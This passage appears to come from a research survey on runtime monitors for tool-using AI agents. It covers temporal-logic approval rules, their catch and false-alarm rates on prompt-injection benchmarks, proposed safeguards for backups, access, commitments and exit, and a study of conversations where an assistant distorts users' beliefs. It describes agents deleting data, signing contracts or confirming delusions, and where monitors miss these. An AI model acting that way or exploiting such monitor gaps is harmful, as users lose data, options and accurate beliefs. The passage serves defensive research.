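The estimates are rough. Each chain came from 30 recorded runs, while Wang and colleagues calculate that a full statistical guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 but flagged 75% of the safe cases at 0.5. The probabilities also depend on how the agent behaves, so a new version of the assistant would need new recorded runs.

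### How far generic rules go

Writing rules for every workplace takes effort, so it would help if a few general ones were enough. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky call: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. For destruction, the rule is

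$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall x\,\big(\text{destroy}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{O}$ means "now or at some earlier step". The researchers replayed recorded runs, so their monitors flagged calls but blocked nothing.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o in AgentDojo, and 71.8% of the 483 recorded attacks in STAC, a collection in which individually ordinary calls add up to harm. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate work also moves money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules suit triage for human review better than automatic blocking.

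Using the account's history as context reduced the payment rule's false alarms. When the rule flagged only payees missing from that history, the share of harmless banking runs it flagged fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Rules of this kind could not catch some other harms, because in roughly 29% of the STAC cases the problem lay in the meaning of a text and not in the type of call.

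The records also lacked information needed to test an option shield. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and so cannot approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user who replies, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. None of the three attack and risk collections that the study examined records the state of the world before and after each call, or whether anyone could undo the call.

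### Stand-ins for an option floor

None of these systems measures what a person can still do. A literal option floor would need a label for every state, and here nobody can list the states. A designer could instead protect particular kinds of options with rules that a gate can check. The following set is an illustration, though published systems contain parts of it:

- The assistant deletes nothing without a tested backup.
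- The person loses no access rights.
- The assistant makes no binding commitment without the person's confirmation.
- An exit stays open: the person can export their data from any new service, and can return to the old one for 90 days.

All four are conditions on what must be true before a call, so they meet Ray's criterion if the tools report the necessary facts. The backup rule, for example, can be written as

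$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall x\,\big(\text{delete}(x) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{change}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{lose copy}(x))\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{restore test}(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{S}$ means "since", so the condition holds if nothing has changed the file or removed its copy since a test successfully restored that copy. The rule must also cover the copies, because otherwise the assistant could delete the original and then its copy.

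The system in *L3M* (2026) saves a file's old contents before a tool overwrites it. It also sorts tools into tiers from read-only to irreversible, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a registry of such reversibility classes. These labels are useful but approximate. Deleting a file is reversible only while a copy exists, and restoring the assistant's own state can't recall an email that someone has already read. For steps that nobody can undo, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists dry runs, staged execution and compensating actions, which offset a step's effects afterwards.

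Suppose someone asks an assistant to move their email and files to a new provider and then close the old account. The table shows some ways this could go wrong and which of the four rules would catch them.

| What the assistant does | Backup | Access rights | Commitment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old mailbox although 300 attachments failed to copy | catches | misses | misses | misses |
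| Moves the family photo album and leaves the person able only to view it | misses | catches | misses | misses |
| Signs a two-year contract to get a discount | misses | misses | catches | misses |
| Chooses a provider that offers no export | misses | misses | misses | catches |
| Closes the old account while the bank still sends login codes there | misses | catches if the record links the bank to that address | misses | limits the damage to 90 days |
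| Tells the landlord that the person "has moved", when only their email address has | misses | misses | catches if a judge recognizes the message as notice | misses |
| Stops halfway, and the old provider later deletes the inactive account | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Files everything where the person can't find it | misses | misses | misses | misses |

The bank codes show why access rights are harder to protect than files. Closing the old email account ends all of the person's rights in it, so a strict rule would block what they asked for. The rule needs an exemption for that account, but the exemption also removes protection from the address that the bank relies on. To catch the problem, the assistant would have to list every service that uses the address. It could search the mailbox for them, but it might miss a service that hasn't sent an email in years.

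An unfinished migration breaks none of the four rules, because the assistant causes the loss by doing nothing. An open duty would help, since the shield would then block the task from ending until the new account works. If the assistant crashes, another program has to detect the unfinished duty and alert somebody.

The rules can also hinder the task. A migration might involve new terms of service at dozens of websites. If each counts as a commitment, the person gets dozens of requests and may approve them without reading them. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on arguments and database contents can raise task success, because they block errors that would leave the data in a state from which the agent can't finish. For example, an assistant can't complete the migration if it has deleted the only copies of 300 attachments.

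The four rules together don't guarantee a floor on a person's options, because they restrict certain kinds of loss but not the total. An assistant could close ten accounts in a month, each with a backup, a confirmation and 90 days to return, and leave the person with very few options by the end of the year. A monthly cap on irreversible calls would limit this, and Ray's theory shows that gates can enforce caps. But under a simple cap, sending a thank-you email would count the same as ending a lease. To weight the calls differently, someone would again have to decide how to measure options.

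### Harm without a tool call

An assistant can also harm a person through what it writes to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

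A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such harm. A language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

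Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study found no actual distortion of value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something often don't come back to report it. The figures cover only one company's assistant, and the study could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

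A filter on tool calls would miss nearly all situational disempowerment, which Sharma and colleagues write "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone who comes to believe that their sister is spying on them can still phone, visit and write to her. They can reach every state they could reach before, so neither the number of options nor measured empowerment changes. If the person copies a message the assistant drafted and sends it themselves, the shield also has no tool call to check.

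A person's goal-based power could in principle fall when they hold a false belief, as it did for the person who didn't know that two buttons had been swapped. But to detect this, the shield would need a model of what the person believes and how each reply changes it. Distorted values are harder to detect. If an assistant talks someone out of wanting to see their sister, the measure still counts the visit as a goal they could attain, so their score stays the same.

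Asking the person to confirm is unlikely to help, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. A classifier could check the text of each conversation instead, but severe cases are so rare that most of its alarms would be false. At the rate in the study, if it caught 90% of the conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about 94% of its alarms would be false.
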